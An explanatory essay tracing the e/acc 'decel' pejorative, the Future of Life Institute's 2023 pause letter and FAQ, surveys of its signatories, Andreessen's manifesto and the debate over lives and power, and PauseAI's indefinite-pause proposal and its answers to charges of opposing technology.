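# Pause advocates, the Future of Life Institute letter and the "decelerationist" label

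## What "decelerationist" means and what the March 2023 letter asked for

"Decelerationist", or "decel", is a pejorative for a person who wants to slow down AI or technology. Mainly supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) use the word, and they apply it to people who want to pause frontier AI. The e/acc movement began online in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible.

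Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and only a few companies can afford to train them. A pause would halt the training of more powerful models, for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions, while existing systems stay in use. The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) on 22 March 2023. FLI is a think tank that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technology. Two months after the letter, Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI.

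Accelerationists also call their opponents "doomers", meaning people who think advanced AI may well destroy humanity. "Doomer" refers to a forecast, while "decel" refers to a policy or an attitude, so a person can fit one label without the other. Somebody who expects a catastrophe may still oppose a pause, thinking it would only hand the lead to less careful developers. Worries about jobs or fake news may also lead people to want a slower pace even if they don't expect extinction.

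### The charge before the letter

The internet-culture site Know Your Meme dates the earliest known e/acc posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when a few Twitter users took credit for inventing a new philosophy. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many people in EA worry about AI. Two members of the e/acc group wrote as Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord.

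On 10 July 2022, more than eight months before FLI published its letter, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) listed counter-points to "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists" in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can compete with people at almost any task.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord argue for market competition by comparing an economy to a population under natural selection. Firms try different things, and resources flow to the ones that turn out useful. Jezos and bayeslord borrow Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, by which average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. On their account, a regulator works from a crude model and patchy information, and makes the system easier to steer by making its parts more alike, which reduces variance and slows adaptation.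 They would therefore let the market find the uses of a new technology, and they contrast this approach with the "anti-AGI factions of EA".

The theorem describes a population that can survive losing its unfit members. It doesn't cover an accident that hurts everybody at once, which is the kind many pause advocates have in mind. Jezos and bayeslord give a partial answer when they say that they feel no particular allegiance to biological life and expect intelligence to move to other materials. This won't reassure readers who do feel that allegiance. They also warn against holding civilization in a "static equilibrium", but they don't name anyone who proposes it.

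The short form "decel" was also in use before the letter. It appears repeatedly in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an unofficial transcript, dated 3 March 2023, of an audio conversation on Twitter. The speakers included Jezos, bayeslord and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October. Jezos said that "Decels want top down control" and called slowing things down and seeking control "the same goal". He reasoned that a varied, fast-changing system is hard to control, so anyone who wants control has a motive to slow it. That is plausible, but it does not follow that anyone who wants to slow the system is after control, and Jezos gave no separate argument for that.

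bayeslord gave a more specific reason for the suspicion. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might wreck civilization by default. bayeslord took Bostrom to be recommending worldwide surveillance and a world government (admitting that this was a very loose paraphrase), and feared that people with money and influence over AI policy were moving the same way.

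Elsewhere in the conversation, a speaker whom diyhpl.us lists as Amjad compared the decels with Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist who wanted to undo industrial society. Amjad thought Kaczynski was more honest, arguing that modern elites don't want to return to a pre-industrial world and only want to control the resources of this one. The remark is hostile, but it implies that the decels do not oppose technology as such. Jezos combined "doomer" and "decel" into "doomercel", and held up Elon Musk, whose name was on FLI's letter nineteen days after the conversation, as a man who wants to accelerate "to the stars".

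### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to pause, immediately and for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. If labs could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

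The letter asked labs and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI wrote, "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and described the pause as a step back from a race towards ever larger models that nobody can predict. It also wanted research to focus on making current systems more accurate, more secure and easier to understand.

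The letter also contains a list of governance measures, which FLI wanted developers and policymakers to speed up:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
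- institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption

The letter is optimistic about technology in places. FLI wrote of a "long AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of the systems they already had. But it also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and said that unelected technology executives must not make such decisions. The e/acc founders Jezos and bayeslord disagree with FLI on these questions as well as on speed. They would accept nonhuman successors, and they trust competition among firms to sort good technology from bad.

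Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). FLI said it was not asking for a ban on all AI research and development, or on systems already on the market, and that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors". Critics had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI replied that the total computation in a training run (the process that produces a model) is a good proxy for the model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, though it did not propose a number.

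FLI answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months is too short for that. This answer works only for a short pause, and in the same document FLI conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It said it hoped the pause would help gather the political will for them. An accelerationist could fairly ask what was supposed to happen once the six months were over.

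The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) favourite precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already halted some experiments because of possible hazards. According to FLI, leading scientists and government experts at the conference prohibited certain experiments and set rules for others to go ahead, and huge progress in biotechnology followed. FLI wrote that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and "subsequently accelerate progress".

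If that is right, a pause advocate can want more technology and still want to stop for a while. Asilomar is weak evidence for this, though. Biotechnology did grow afterwards, but the halt may not have been the reason, and FLI offered no evidence on what would have happened without it. The scientists at Asilomar were also mostly academics who agreed to restrain themselves, whereas FLI was addressing companies in a commercial race. In a footnote to the letter itself, FLI gave other precedents for a pause: human cloning, changes to the human germline (the genes that people pass on to their children), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. Several of these are poor examples of a short break before faster progress. Reproductive cloning is still illegal in many countries, and few people want eugenics to resume.

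### Why the early signatories signed

FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others, and most signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. FLI counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023 and 31,810 in August 2026. The PDF edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists prominent signatories including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the chief executive of the AI company Stability AI, and Tom Gruber, who led the team that designed Apple's assistant Siri. In the Twitter conversation, Amjad had asked what the rationalists, the online community around much AI-safety thinking, had ever built, but that jibe would not work against these signatories.

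It is hard to tell from a signature what the signer wanted. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked signatories directly. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, as well as nearly all the early signatories with MIT connections, who they thought would read a message from an MIT address. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations in person or by call and the rest through forms.

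Almost none of them had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, who runs a British research firm, doubted that any signatory had expected one. More of them wanted a pause than expected one, but support for it was far from universal. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought stepping back would be "a particularly wise decision". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

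Struckman and Kupiec report that every signatory they heard from thought the current speed of AI development was a mistake and signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Some hoped the letter would let companies be careful without looking weak to competitors. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, who he said would make a difference, unlike a thousand signatures. Others mainly wanted people outside the field to notice.

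Their reasons mostly concerned more immediate problems than extinction, such as misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the power of a few companies. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. These people wanted AI to go slower but were not doomers, which is some evidence that the two insults describe different groups. They also didn't seem hostile to technology. Every respondent was hopeful about some part of AI, and their hopes included drug discovery, fusion energy and wider access to education.

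They disagreed widely about how much to slow AI development. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, but he wanted outsiders to be able to inspect training data and methods. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), wanted strong rules for industry that did not restrict research. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought it unsafe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4, because he considered even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity too high. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand came nearest to answering the e/acc argument about trial and error. He said that developers of ordinary software try something, see what goes wrong and revise, but that with AI there may be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right".

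These findings are only suggestive. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for an MIT course, nobody peer-reviewed it, and they acknowledged that the sample was tiny and biased. About three-quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute. The method also favours MIT, and early signatories, many of whom FLI had approached personally, may differ from the thousands who signed after the press coverage. The interviews don't show what FLI's own staff wanted; the letter and the FAQ are better evidence of that.

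### Three scopes of slowing

People who want to "slow down AI" may disagree about how much to slow. They may want to slow only frontier AI, which in practice means the few largest training runs. They may want to slow all AI, including small models and everyday products. Or they may oppose technological progress in general. An accelerationist can apply the pejorative "decel" to all of these people, but it is a fair description of the last group and a rather misleading one for somebody who objects to a handful of training runs.

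The main clauses of the letter sort as follows.

| What FLI wrote | What it would slow |
|---|---|
| Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Frontier AI only |
| Governments impose a moratorium if labs cannot agree quickly | Frontier AI only, by law |
| Develop powerful AI only once there is good reason for confidence in its effects | Frontier AI, with no end date |
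| Turn research towards making current systems safer and more accurate | Nothing overall; it moves effort from one kind of work to another |
| Regulators, audits, liability and watermarks | Possibly AI in general, depending on the rules |
| Public money for safety research | Nothing; it would speed up one field |
| Cite earlier halts to cloning and similar work | Those practices, and not technology in general |

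No clause in the letter opposes technological progress in general, and the two that would stop anyone's work apply only to frontier AI. The letter's text therefore supports the label "decelerationist" in the sense of someone who wants frontier AI to go slower, but not in the sense of an opponent of technology. FLI didn't use "decel" or "decelerationist" in the letter or the FAQ, so neither document shows whether FLI would have accepted the label in the narrow sense.

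Two rows give more support to an accelerationist's objections. One is the condition about confidence. The six-month term does not limit it, and FLI did not say who would decide when confidence was high enough, so a strict judge could block frontier development for years. FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, openly sets a condition of this kind. The other row is the fixed threshold. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a threshold that affected very few companies in 2023 would affect many more a few years later, unless somebody changed it.

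The other is regulation. FLI did not limit liability or watermarks to models above GPT-4, and such rules could apply to small developers as well as large ones. People disagree about whether they would slow AI. Winfield told Struckman and Kupiec that rules made aviation both safe and innovative, because common standards let engineers build on each other's work. Jezos and bayeslord argue that over-regulation makes firms more alike and so slows progress. If they count FLI's list as over-regulation, then by their reasoning a liability rule for chatbots is deceleration even if nobody pauses training.

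## How accelerationists applied the label after the letter, 2023–2024

The founders of e/acc did not lead the public opposition to FLI's letter. Soon after it came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, and thought the economist Tyler Cowen was the "de facto opposition leader". The other critics he covered included the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Arvind Narayanan, but not Verdon or bayeslord. The critics' main complaints, none of which depended on the word "decel", were that regulation rarely works as intended, that China might gain, and that FLI had mixed up present harms with speculative ones.

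### From Twitter to the newspapers

Marc Andreessen brought the idea to a much larger audience on 16 October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote, "Our enemy is deceleration, de-growth, depopulation", and described all three as a fashionable wish among elites for fewer people, less energy and more death. He also complained of a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology and listed the names it had used, starting with "existential risk". His reading list of "patron saints" began with Beff Jezos and bayeslord. But he did not use the short form "decel" or mention FLI, its letter or PauseAI in the manifesto.

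The manifesto did not use the word "decel", but 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, published the same month, tied it to e/acc's talk of good accelerationists and evil "decels". The writer expected to be called a decel for criticizing Andreessen, and thought Andreessen was attacking a strawman because most reasonable people like technology in the abstract. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) read one of his claims as referring to any pause on AI development, and noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him.

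The movement got still more attention in December, when Forbes revealed that Verdon was Beff Jezos. In *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, Baker-White (2023) reported that Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and several dozen other prominent technologists had begun to align with e/acc. A few days later Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, a New York Times column, described an e/acc nightclub party with a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". He explained "decels" and "doomers" together, as either people who worry about AI safety or regulators who want to slow AI down.

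That explanation covers FLI, but also a safety researcher who opposes any pause. In a piece from September 2023 or later, Studio Dirt instead equated decels with "de-growthers" and listed them separately from doomers and from "safetycels", who want safety to come first. FLI's staff would probably be safetycels under this scheme. The word has since become looser, and 404 Media even applied it to President Trump in a later headline, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

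### Were pause advocates the model "decels"?

E/acc's founders were using "decel" before PauseAI or the letter existed, so the label cannot originally have been modeled on either. FLI itself, however, is older than e/acc.

Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in the Winter 2024 issue of The New Atlantis, is a long and sympathetic account of e/acc. She treats the letter as a turning point, AI's "moment of self-doubt". She argues that technologists usually promote an invention for decades before society has second thoughts. With AI, some of the technologists had second thoughts before anybody had shown much harm, and she thinks e/acc was a reaction to this.

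She defines decels as proponents of "a passive, overly cautious approach to the future", but her typical example is an employee of a large company rather than FLI. She writes, "If decels had a face in tech, it would be Big Tech employees", meaning people who settled for promotions when they could have built something new.

This fits what Verdon has said about the movement's origins. He worked on machine learning at a large technology company, quit after three years, moved back in with his parents and bought $100,000 worth of processors to start his own firm. Asparouhova quotes him saying that e/acc came from talented engineers "crushed by top-down bureaucracy". By his account, the movement began with a grievance against employers, about ten months before FLI published its letter.

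Statements that directly name the pause advocates are rare. No dated statement from 2023 or 2024 has come to light in which Verdon, bayeslord, Andreessen or Tan calls FLI, its letter or PauseAI "decel". One may well exist, since e/acc supporters argued mostly in tweets and live audio, and few people transcribed the audio. Some of the four had good opportunities to use the label, including Verdon in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview dated 29 December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). Fridman read out four safety proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and Bengio had signed FLI's letter. Verdon discussed the proposals but did not mention the letter or FLI in the first hour, which contains most of the talk about AI's dangers.

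He told Fridman that people could join the acceleration of civilization or "decelerate and move back in the forest" and give up technology. "Those are the two paths forward, at least to me," he said. Someone who wants to halt a few training runs and keep using GPT-4 fits neither path. At another point, he moved within a few sentences from the degrowth movement, which wants a smaller economy, to the danger of "slowing down AI progress to have only a few players". He seems to regard a limited halt as one step in a general retreat, which would explain why he felt no need for a separate word for it.

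By May 2024 Verdon, an e/acc founder, had also debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, who had signed FLI's letter. The recording's title, *Showdown between eacc leader and doomer*, uses "doomer" for Leahy rather than "decelerationist".

The two camps were also closer on safety research than their insults suggest. According to Asparouhova, bayeslord said he did not want to see another tweet claiming that e/acc opposed alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. "On the contrary, we think reliability engineering is valuable work", he wrote, adding that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

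Verdon used the same phrase with Fridman and argued that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He reasoned that liable customers would refuse to buy unreliable systems, so developers would spend whatever reliability required, and outside auditors would appear because buyers would want proof. FLI had asked for liability and auditing too, but it wanted governments to build these institutions before developers went further, while Verdon expected the market to produce most of them as development continued. His mechanism is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. But it works only if somebody notices the fault and is still alive to sue, so it does little about the accidents that worry FLI most.

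### Would a pause cost lives?

In his best-known argument against slowing down, Andreessen wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called deaths "a form of murder" if an AI that was blocked from existing could have prevented them.

In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, a reply published in Fortune the next day, David Meyer (2023) asked, "Is anyone seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine?" He also asked about the lives that AI might end. Meyer allowed that a few people see no good in the technology, such as Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who he said finds no positive use for generative AI. FLI did not take that position. Its proposed pause would have left existing systems running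 and allowed a lab to keep training a small model to read X-rays.

Accelerationists doubt that medicine can easily be separated from frontier AI. Andreessen described AI as "a universal problem solver", and if he is right, the next general model may be the one that finds a cure. Verdon made the point more fully in a later interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold. He said that the rate of discovery depends on how many highly intelligent minds, human or artificial, are at work, and gave nuclear fusion as an example of a problem that very clever people have not yet solved. On this view, a halt to frontier training delays every field that needs difficult thinking.

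Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, took the opposite view on the letter's first anniversary. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that there was "no reason to believe" that vastly more powerful and uncontrollable systems were necessary for better healthcare and new science. He wanted investment in controllable systems aimed at specific problems. Both sides were predicting what future models would add, and Aguirre gave no evidence for his prediction. "No reason" was too strong, because general systems could already do much more than they could a few years earlier.

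Even if the accelerationists are right about frontier models, a pause would not necessarily cause more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a medical advance would save 100,000 people a year and a six-month pause delays it by the full six months. The delay would then result in 50,000 deaths. About eight billion people are alive, so a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 160,000 would save as many, on average. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody knows whether six months would have lowered the risk at all. But Andreessen needs a further premise, either that the danger is tiny or that a pause would not reduce it, and he doesn't argue for either in any detail in his manifesto.

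Verdon would reject the calculation. He told Fridman that estimates of the chance of doom are "very sloppy", because small uncertainties in a chaotic system soon become large ones and people are biased towards imagining frightening futures. That warning is reasonable, but it also applies to the benefits, and he told Hsu that nobody can estimate the reward humanity would give up by stopping AI. He relies instead on physics, arguing that systems which grow are more likely to persist. Even if that is true in general, it doesn't follow that humans would survive.

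The argument that slowing AI down would lose lives is stronger than the claims Andreessen made alongside it. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* argued in October 2023 that he would have had a powerful case about the risks of slowing down if he had stopped after the passage on medicine. But he went on to list "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology, although his own firm has a written code of ethics.

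### Would a pause concentrate power?

The other argument behind the label is that slowing AI leaves fewer people in control of it. Verdon explained this to Fridman with an analogy from quantum computing, his former field. Because quantum computers are fragile, engineers spread each piece of information over many components so that damage to one doesn't destroy it. Verdon thinks AI should have the same protection, because if a few people control it, an enemy only has to corrupt or replace them. His example was OpenAI, where a handful of board members had come close to breaking up the company a month earlier.

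Verdon was especially worried that close ties between large AI firms and governments could produce a "government backed AI cartel" with a monopoly on the technology. He therefore adopted the slogan "separation of AI and state" and supported open-source models that stay close behind the leading ones. He was still making the case a year later. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2024, described his company's aim as making sure that AGI comes quickly and stays beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

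Fridman objected that both deceleration and acceleration can either centralize or decentralize power. Verdon's immediate reply, about market incentives for reliability, did not address this objection. The reactions to FLI's letter support Fridman's point. Some critics told Mowshowitz's readers that enforcing a pause would entrench the companies already ahead. Others feared that it would erase OpenAI's lead. Mowshowitz estimated that at most four organizations could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 in the following six months. A voluntary pause would have restrained those four and left smaller competitors free to catch up.

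Verdon's argument is stronger when applied to a long pause that governments enforce. Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, unintentionally gave it some support six months after the letter. He told Reed Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that governments should monitor the largest computing centres, which are few and visible from space. But he found the trend towards small, efficient models "even more scary", and compared it to nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase. If dangerous systems will one day run on ordinary hardware, governments may have to monitor far more than a few large buildings to prevent them.

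Verdon and Hsu took this argument to its conclusion in the Manifold interview, which dates from mid-2026. The podcast page gives no date, but the interview was recorded at the Manifest conference in Berkeley, mentions that week's dispute over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and was online by 2 July 2026. It is therefore evidence of how Verdon's argument developed, not of what he thought of the letter in 2023. Hsu argued that if one country, such as Singapore, kept building AI, it would win, so controlling AI would take a world government. He said that government would decide which systems anyone could build, and the people in charge of it could control everybody else. Verdon agreed, adding that those in charge would have to police "every ounce of compute" and every person in a basement.

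Near the end of the interview, the filmmaker John Greer asked Verdon whether he would want China to stop frontier development if the United States did. Verdon replied that both countries would continue in secret even if they signed a deal, because "there's too much upside". Taken together, his answers imply that a pause would fail if loosely enforced and end in tyranny if strictly enforced. Pause advocates need to show that there is a workable option between the two. Tegmark had sketched one in 2023, when he said that each government has its own reasons to stop its companies from building something that could overthrow it, and that governments could then negotiate as the Americans and Soviets did over nuclear weapons. He called Chinese competition an "overhyped" problem. His approach avoids a world government, but it relies on every capable state seeing the danger as he does.

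FLI also saw itself as the side opposing concentrated power. Aguirre listed "extreme concentration of power into the hands of a few unelected individuals" among the risks of the race, referring to the people running AI companies. Verdon fears a similar outcome, but he worries more about the state and its favoured firms, while Aguirre worries more about firms that no state controls.

### What FLI said in reply

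Neither Tegmark nor Aguirre used "decel" or "decelerationist" in his retrospective on the letter. Tegmark came closest when he told Albergotti that many people had been anxious about AI but kept quiet "out of fear of being branded Luddite scaremongers". He said his main goal had been to make them feel safe discussing whether "to slow down some things". This fear predated the letter, and he did not attribute the insult to e/acc. He had not expected an immediate pause, as he also told The Guardian (2023), and he blamed a "race to the bottom" for the companies' failure to stop.

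When Albergotti asked whether all automation research should end, Tegmark answered, "We didn't call for a pause on everything," implying that he wanted to slow only some of it. He also predicted that safety standards like those for new medicines would themselves pause some work until companies could meet them. An accelerationist would call that deceleration by regulation, and Tegmark would probably have agreed that the standards would slow some work.

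The Future of Life Institute's public language in this period was more about control than speed. In its statement *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Aguirre said that leaders must be able to steer AI development and halt it when it becomes dangerous, but that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". Tegmark warned there that an arms race could ruin the "amazing futures possible with AI".

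Six months later Aguirre argued that safety rules protect progress, using nuclear power as his example, as Andreessen had. Andreessen considered the failure to build more nuclear power stations a catastrophe caused by excessive caution. Aguirre blamed the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, which he attributed largely to poor training and safety standards. He said it had effectively shut down the American industry, and he expected a similar disaster to do the same to AI. Both may be partly right about nuclear power, since a bad accident can lead to rules that outlast their usefulness.

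## How PauseAI has answered the charge of opposing technology

PauseAI asks for a pause with no end date, whereas FLI asked for one of at least six months, so PauseAI is an easier target for the label "decel." Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job on hold, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Seven people came to its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI has since reported thousands of supporters and an organized presence in more than 15 countries, on about $600,000 in total.

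### What PauseAI wants to stop

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty that every member state of the United Nations would sign. The treaty would set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and developers would need its approval both to train large models and to release them. They could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A system counts as more powerful if it passes any one of three marks:

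- more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training
- capabilities that people expect to exceed GPT-4's

The proposal exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would stay legal, as would most future models. The ban would last until people know how to build "provably safe AI" and have it under democratic control.

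PauseAI starts from roughly the same small group of training runs as FLI's letter, but it distinguishes its proposal from FLI's on duration. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong* describes a pause of "indeterminate length" that is "NOT like the six-month pause". PauseAI argues that a fixed-term pause would give less careful companies time to catch up and then let everyone carry on. If the pause ends only when developers can prove their systems safe, it matters less who has caught up. Some researchers suspect that nobody can solve the alignment problem, and in that case PauseAI says "we should never allow training of such systems".

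The proposal also goes well beyond frontier training. PauseAI gives a model of one billion parameters as an example of a training run that would need the agency's approval. That is a thousandth of the trillion-parameter mark, and small enough to run on a phone. PauseAI also expects training to get so cheap that people might one day build a superintelligence on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on advances in chip design, photonic chips and quantum computing. On its page about the risks of a pause, PauseAI says it supports pausing the relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms.

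Better chips are also used for weather forecasting, film-making and games, and Verdon used to work in quantum computing. These measures are hard to reconcile with the FAQ, where PauseAI says it would ban "only the development of the largest general-purpose AI systems". They would slow a good deal of computing, though they do not amount to opposing technology in general.

PauseAI includes hardware because of a problem known as overhang. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows 16-fold over a ten-year pause and 256-fold over a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could train far more powerful models, with little time to study the steps in between.

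Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks people exaggerate the hardware overhang problem. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (29 February 2024), she pointed out that data centres are the main buyers of the most advanced chips. If they stopped buying, manufacturers would make fewer chips and progress would slow. This is a reasonable answer to the overhang argument, but accelerationists could use it against pause advocates, because it implies that even a pause that exempts hardware would slow hardware down.

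She was also less firm than the FAQ about what a pause would exempt. She said PauseAI's goal is an outcome, not a particular policy, and she would not say that the group was "committed to exempting other areas". She disliked making AI unaffordable through rules on training data, because such rules would hide the real reason for stopping, which is danger. The written proposal, however, recommends banning training on copyrighted material, partly because it "slows down progress towards superintelligence".

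### Techno-optimists, by their own account

In its FAQ, PauseAI answers the question "Aren't you just scared of changes and new technology?" by saying that most people in the group "consider themselves techno-optimists", and that many love gadgets or work on AI. It says many of them had been excited about what AI could do for humanity, which made the danger hard to accept.

PauseAI cites no survey of its members for this, but some anecdotal support comes from a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024). Meindertsma told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that many of the protesters were AI engineers, software engineers or others with technical backgrounds. The largest protest at that point had drawn perhaps twenty people, and he wanted a more diverse crowd. If he got one, the description may fit the present membership less well than it fit the founders.

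PauseAI's description of itself is also partly a matter of presentation. In a statement of its values, the group advises members to take extra care not to look crazy and to emphasize that many of them have technical backgrounds. It therefore had a reason to deny opposing technology whether or not the denial was true. Its actions are better evidence. It uses AI models to translate and improve its website, and it warns members against "purity spirals about being against AI", a warning that a group opposed to technology on principle would hardly need.

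Nobody at PauseAI is known to have accepted, rejected or joked about the word "decel". The known replies are to charges of being anti-AI, anti-progress or a Luddite.

The label "anti-AI" seems to annoy PauseAI most. In November 2025 the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and two people writing on PauseAI's behalf complained in the comments that the label misrepresented them. One wrote that "we are anti-AGI, this is COMPLETELY different", and said that the people who called PauseAI anti-AI were usually lobbyists for big technology companies. Transformer updated the article to clarify that not all the groups oppose all forms of AI. In April 2026, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* still had "anti-AI groups" in its headline.

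PauseAI can't blame lobbyists alone for the charge that it opposes technology. Meindertsma told Greenberg that before the Brussels protest, he had described it to a journalist as probably "the first anti-AI protest in the world". He went on to explain that he meant a pause on a dangerous technology, but a reporter who called the protest "anti-AI" would have been using his own description.

Elmore, unusually, partly defends the Luddites. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, she said that they did not fear technology. She described them as skilled workers who saw that factory owners would cut them out of the earnings and who broke machines to gain bargaining power. She wasn't sure that this was a good thing to do. FLI's Max Tegmark had spoken of people's fear of being called Luddites, but Elmore questioned whether the name should be an insult at all.

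Will Petillo joked about e/acc, though not about "decel", in his 2025 April Fools' post, *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*. Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo* (2025) introduces him as the leader of PauseAI's onboarding team. In the post, he advised accelerationists to accept some safety measures now because a disaster could turn the public against AI, an argument FLI's Anthony Aguirre had made in earnest. He told pause advocates that small safety measures might only prevent the accidents that would alert people to the danger. At the end he withdrew his proposal, saying that AI safety is not a game, then conceded that this was a weak argument against it.

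### Meindertsma's reply to the accelerationists

Meindertsma told Greenberg that most of the backlash against PauseAI came from e/acc supporters on Twitter. He did not discuss what they called him, but he tried to present their case fairly. He thought their main argument was that AI poses no catastrophic risk, which he found "hopelessly naive". He treated their other argument, that everybody should have a powerful AI so that nobody can dominate, more carefully.

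Meindertsma expected a world with many superintelligences to be unstable. Somebody would use theirs to seize land or disable the others, and before long only one might be left. He therefore thought many accelerationists ought to support a pause, to allow time to work out how to distribute the power. Verdon would presumably answer that whoever enforces the pause already holds the power. Meindertsma did not address that objection. He said that putting all further frontier development into one organization under democratic control would probably be safer than the current race. PauseAI does not propose this, and its page on the risks of a pause includes Verdon's own objection that a single organization is a single point of failure.

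Greenberg pressed hardest on what "provably safe" means. He pointed out that an AI that can find security holes in a company's own code can also find them in other people's. It seems the only way to guarantee that nobody misuses this ability is to leave it out. Even a flashlight isn't provably safe, because somebody could hit you over the head with it. Meindertsma conceded nearly all of this. He had no idea how to build a provably safe system, did not know exactly how to define one, and was not convinced that anybody could build one. He hoped that mathematicians and safety experts would agree on a standard.

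When Greenberg said that AI companies might find this frustratingly vague, Meindertsma replied that "pressing pause is a reversible option", while building superhuman intelligence is not. This is the best argument he gave, and it doesn't depend on a precise definition of safety. If you can't tell whether a step is dangerous and you can't undo it, it makes sense to wait. But a pause is reversible only if somebody has the authority to end it and some way to tell when. It would also do harm while it lasted, if accelerationists are right that delays lead to deaths. Meindertsma accepted that pausing has drawbacks, and told Greenberg, "You don't want to pause too early".

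### "Pausing AI Is Progress"

Elmore and Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, attacked the accelerationists' idea of progress more directly in *Pausing AI Is Progress*, an essay for PauseAI's newsletter. The essay begins with the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door in midair. The aircraft is recent and very complex, but people want progress in aircraft to bring safety above all. Elmore and De Simone conclude that technology progresses when it becomes more reliable, safer and easier to get, not simply when it reaches the market sooner.

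PauseAI admits that a pause would bring no new frontier models. It thinks research, learning and public debate would fill the time, and that people would then have better choices about what to build.

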